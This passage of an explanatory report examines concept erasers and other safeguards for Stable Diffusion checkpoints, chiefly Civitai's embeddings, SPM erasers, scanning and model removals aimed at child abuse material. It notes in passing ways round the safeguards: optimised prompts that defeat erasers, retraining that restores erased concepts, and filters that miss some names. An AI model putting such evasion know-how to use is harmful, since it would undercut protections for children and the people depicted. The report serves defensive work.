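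Erasers for individual people would do little about this. Wagner and Cetinic found 16,078 names, while loading 50 celebrity erasers together was enough to reduce SD v1.4's output to noise. Some targets are Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, whom the base model probably can't draw. The add-on supplies their faces, so an eraser trained on the base model would have nothing to learn from. A host that wants to prevent sexual images of these people has to suppress the sexual content instead.

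Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded checkpoints the single-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings and starting noise. The women were mostly nude, and the men often wore professional clothes. SD v1.5 and SDXL showed the same bias less strongly. The evidence is sample images, and some of the ten checkpoints specialise in sexual content, but it suggests that nudity in response to harmless prompts is much more common on derived checkpoints than on their base models. A prompt filter won't stop it, and SPM's gate, which also depends on the prompt, is poorly suited to preventing it.

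### Civitai's safety embedding

Civitai first tried to suppress a concept in its generator with an embedding, a learned word vector that the site adds to the user's prompt. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* says Civitai introduced it in December 2023, after the outlet reported that users were generating images that could count as child sexual abuse material. Whenever the site detected a mature theme in a prompt, it automatically added the embedding to keep children out of the image. By the evening of the launch, it had applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million images. A host can therefore deploy a safeguard quickly, but the figure doesn't measure how often this one worked. Civitai also had a similar, optional embedding for making images less sexually explicit.

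A positive embedding is added to the prompt, while a negative one replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so that guidance pushes the image away from whatever the embedding represents. *InjectableResource*, a public copy of embeddings that Civitai added to prompts, contains two negative embeddings and one positive one.

An embedding, like the anchors of Li, Fu and colleagues, fits any checkpoint whose text encoder uses vectors of the same size, so Civitai was already relying on transfer. The public copy comes with a warning that the embeddings affect reproducibility. Someone who repeats a prompt at home without them gets a different picture, even with the same checkpoint and starting noise.

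Civitai also began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. 404 Media found that the filter blocked some well-known names, but the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities. OctoML, which supplied the computing, put its own filter on every image and then ended the contract. Any company involved in a hosted service can add such safeguards, but someone generating images at home doesn't depend on those companies.

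### From the embedding to SPM

In April 2024, Civitai announced that it was using SPM to remove the concept of children from existing models. Many open models were trained on both pictures of children and adult sexual images, and can combine the two. Removing either concept should prevent the combination. Choosing children as the target also makes testing easier, because a company can check whether they still appear in harmless pictures without generating abuse material, which is illegal. The announcement mentions "promising results" but gives no figures.

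Civitai later published its training code, with separate configurations for SD 1.5, SDXL and Pony Diffusion. SD 1.5 and SDXL need separate erasers because their layers have different shapes. Pony, however, is a fine-tune of SDXL, so an SDXL eraser should load onto it. Civitai may have given Pony its own configuration because it found that SDXL erasers transferred poorly, but it hasn't published a comparison. The eraser might also have needed different words for the same concept, because Pony's users write many of their prompts as image-board tags.

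There is only one configuration for SD 1.5. Civitai presumably uses erasers trained with that configuration on all the SD 1.5 derivatives in its generator, which would make this the largest known use of transferred erasers. It shows that a host can run them at scale, but without scores for individual checkpoints, we can't tell from it how well they transfer.

Civitai trains an SPM for each concept and then merges them into a single file, "just like you would do with multiple LoRAs". Adding the erasers together keeps each one at full strength. Averaging five of them would leave each at a fifth of its strength, and some might then have no visible effect unless the host raised the adapter strength to 5. Civitai doesn't say in its instructions which method it uses, but it recommends testing the merged file on everything the separate erasers were trained for.

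Merging also removes the option of a separate gate for each concept, since one file has one strength. But it saves time, because each separately loaded SPM adds 0.15 seconds to an image by Lyu's timings. Civitai told the child-safety nonprofit Thorn that it had flagged 252,511 prompts as attempts to produce abuse material, or 0.027% of all requests, which implies about 935 million requests. At one image per request, a single SPM would have added about 39,000 GPU hours. For a host this large, the time a shared eraser adds to each image matters much more than the training time it saves.

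### How well the erasers worked on Civitai

In *From Regex to Real-Time* (November 2025), Civitai reports that at the start of the year it relied on pattern matching for 18,000 concepts and their variations, an outside service that checked prompts, and SPMs. Its assessment, "It worked. Mostly.", probably refers to all three safeguards, so it is little evidence of how well SPMs worked on their own. Civitai's main complaint was that every new problem needed an engineer to write a fix, which took days. Training and testing another eraser would have the same drawback.

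Civitai says it began scanning generated images with a vision-language model in March 2025. This was probably an upgrade, because *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), which covers November 2024 to January 2025, describes automated scanning of everything the generator produced, with an accuracy of 75% to 80%. Portnoff works at Thorn, which collects such information from companies without auditing it.

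The scanning and the human review that followed found 178 AI-generated images of child abuse. These images got past the prompt filters, and past the SPMs if the models that produced them had SPMs loaded. This count can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many such images the generator would have produced without erasers or how many the scanner missed. But it shows why a host can't rely on an eraser alone. Over 935 million requests, a failure that affects one request in 100,000 would happen more than 9,000 times.

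The safeguards that Civitai described as running in November 2025 include text scanning, image classification and user ratings, but not SPMs, although the company doesn't say it has dropped them. An image classifier has an advantage over an eraser because it examines the finished picture, so the host can use the same one for every checkpoint. It still needs testing on different styles, but changes to a checkpoint's weights can't stop the classifier from loading or alter how it works internally.

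### Checkpoints that people download

Civitai's erasers originally applied only to images generated on its own site. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) lists this as a gap, because people could download the same models without an eraser. Civitai restricted some models to its own generator, which is the surest way to keep an eraser in place. But this works only if nobody has already downloaded the model, and it prevents people from modifying the checkpoint, which is why many want a copy.

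The alternative is to merge the eraser into each checkpoint before offering it for download. If erasers transferred well, this would take little work, because the same file could go into every derivative of SD 1.5. By early 2025, Civitai had tried this on one series of models and was testing whether it could do the same for all SD 1.5 derivatives. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), which covers the year to April 2025, describes the work at the same stage. Neither report gives test results or explains what was delaying the work.

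When Civitai found a model that could produce child abuse images, it usually removed the model instead of repairing it. By April 2025 it had removed 282 such models and put 15 of them back with safeguards. The number removed had risen from 198 since the previous report, but the number put back had not changed. Many of the rest may not have been worth repairing, but the figures suggest that erasure was a minor part of how Civitai dealt with downloadable models.

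Removing a model from a website doesn't delete the copies people already have. After the ban on models of real people, users saved the banned files and uploaded them elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Replacing a checkpoint with an erased version would likewise leave the older version in circulation. Further training can also restore the erased concept, as Kim and Suriyakumar's experiments showed.

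A licence change in July 2025 shows how much more control a host has over its own generator than over downloaded models. Stability AI, which released many of the Stable Diffusion models, banned sexually explicit uses in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which also covers people who run the models themselves. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the site withdrew Stability AI's core models, including SD 3 and SD 3.5, from its generator a day before the policy took effect. It also withdrew 563 LoRAs, merges and other derivatives from the generator, but left them available for download. SD 1.5, SDXL and SDXL's derivatives were unaffected.

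Civitai could have tried loading a nudity eraser onto the affected models instead, but it had little reason to, since few people used the derivatives and an eraser that sometimes fails wouldn't guarantee compliance with a ban. Good average transfer is enough for a user who wants fewer unwanted images, but a company with a legal duty needs to know how often the eraser fails.

Safeguards for downloadable models depend on the people who make and share checkpoints. The nonprofit Thorn argues in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) that better precautions by SD 1.5's original developers would probably have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who fine-tuned it had also taken them. Some hobbyists do take precautions. One such hobbyist, who produces merges of the video model LTX 2, wrote *AIGen Safeguard Tool* to alter a text encoder so that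 chosen prompts stop working, with "pizza" as the example. A hobbyist could use a transferable eraser for the same purpose without training anything. This would protect against accidental use and make misuse less convenient, but a determined user could still find an unaltered model.

Developers also learn much less about how their safeguards perform on downloaded software. Invoke, which offers its image generator both as a hosted service and as free software, told Thorn that it had detected 2,822 prohibited prompts on the hosted service. It had no figures for the free version because it can't observe how people use it. The publisher of an eraser can't observe its use either, so it has to find problems through testing before release or reports from users.

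### What the publisher of an eraser should state

Lyu's team lists its released erasers by concept under the heading "SD v1.x", and says they transfer to SD v1.5, Dreamshaper-8 and "any other similar community models". A user can't tell from this whether a particular checkpoint is similar enough, or what eraser strength it needs. The table shows what a fuller entry for the team's nudity eraser could contain, using results from earlier sections.

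| Item | What is known |
|---|---|
| Base model | SD v1.4 |
| Recommended strength | 2.0, though it is unclear whether this multiplies the gate's value or replaces it |
| Result on the base model | 85.3% fewer exposed body parts on I2P prompts |
| Resistance to attack on the base model | 91.55% of optimised prompts still succeed |
| Result on ChilloutMix | Successful sample images for eight prompts, strength not stated |
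| Result on DreamShaper | One prompt, which failed at strength 1.0 and succeeded at 2.0 |
| Side effects on ChilloutMix and DreamShaper | No scores |

Loading software won't check whether an eraser matches a checkpoint, so the publisher should name the base model and every checkpoint tested. Popular checkpoints go through many releases, so the publisher should also give the exact version of each. A digital fingerprint of the checkpoint file would be better. Civitai already uses fingerprints to block banned models from being uploaded again, and a loading program could use them to warn users about untested checkpoints. An eraser file could also carry its own list of tested checkpoints and strengths, since many add-on files already contain training details, which Wagner and Cetinic extracted.

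When publishers give a strength, they should also name the software and say whether the gate was on, since the same value can have very different effects with and without the gate. If the right strength differs between checkpoints, they should give a value for each.

The wording of test prompts also matters. Of the about 11,000 popular add-ons whose captioning system Wagner and Cetinic could identify, more than 70% had captions in the style of Danbooru, an anime image board that describes pictures with short tags. An eraser tested only on ordinary English sentences might miss the same concept in a prompt made of tags. Publishing all the test prompts would let users repeat the test on private fine-tunes and new merges.

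The number of prompts determines how strong a claim the publisher can make. If an eraser succeeds on all of $n$ randomly chosen prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 300 prompts, that limit is 1%. Generating 300 images with the eraser and 300 without it takes about half an hour per checkpoint at Lyu's speeds. Ten popular checkpoints would take about five hours, which is feasible even for a hobbyist. Testing against optimised attacks would take longer, and a publisher who skips it should say so.

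To measure side effects, publishers should compare images from the same checkpoint before and after loading the eraser. The images should cover neighbouring concepts and whatever the checkpoint was made to draw, such as an anime style or the subject of a DreamBooth fine-tune. Publishers should also say how many other erasers were loaded during the test, because the damage grows as people combine them. Thorn observes that many hobbyists doubt whether safeguards work, and suggests that before-and-after figures would help persuade them.

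Naming an eraser's target reveals little new information. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that the weight changes themselves can reveal which concepts someone has erased. A list of checkpoints on which the eraser fails is more sensitive. Civitai raised a similar concern with Thorn about adding safety details to model pages, which could direct abusers to unprotected models. For a Snoopy eraser, the publisher can list the failures. For an eraser aimed at child abuse material, it would be safer to list the checkpoints that passed and send the failures privately to the sites that host them.
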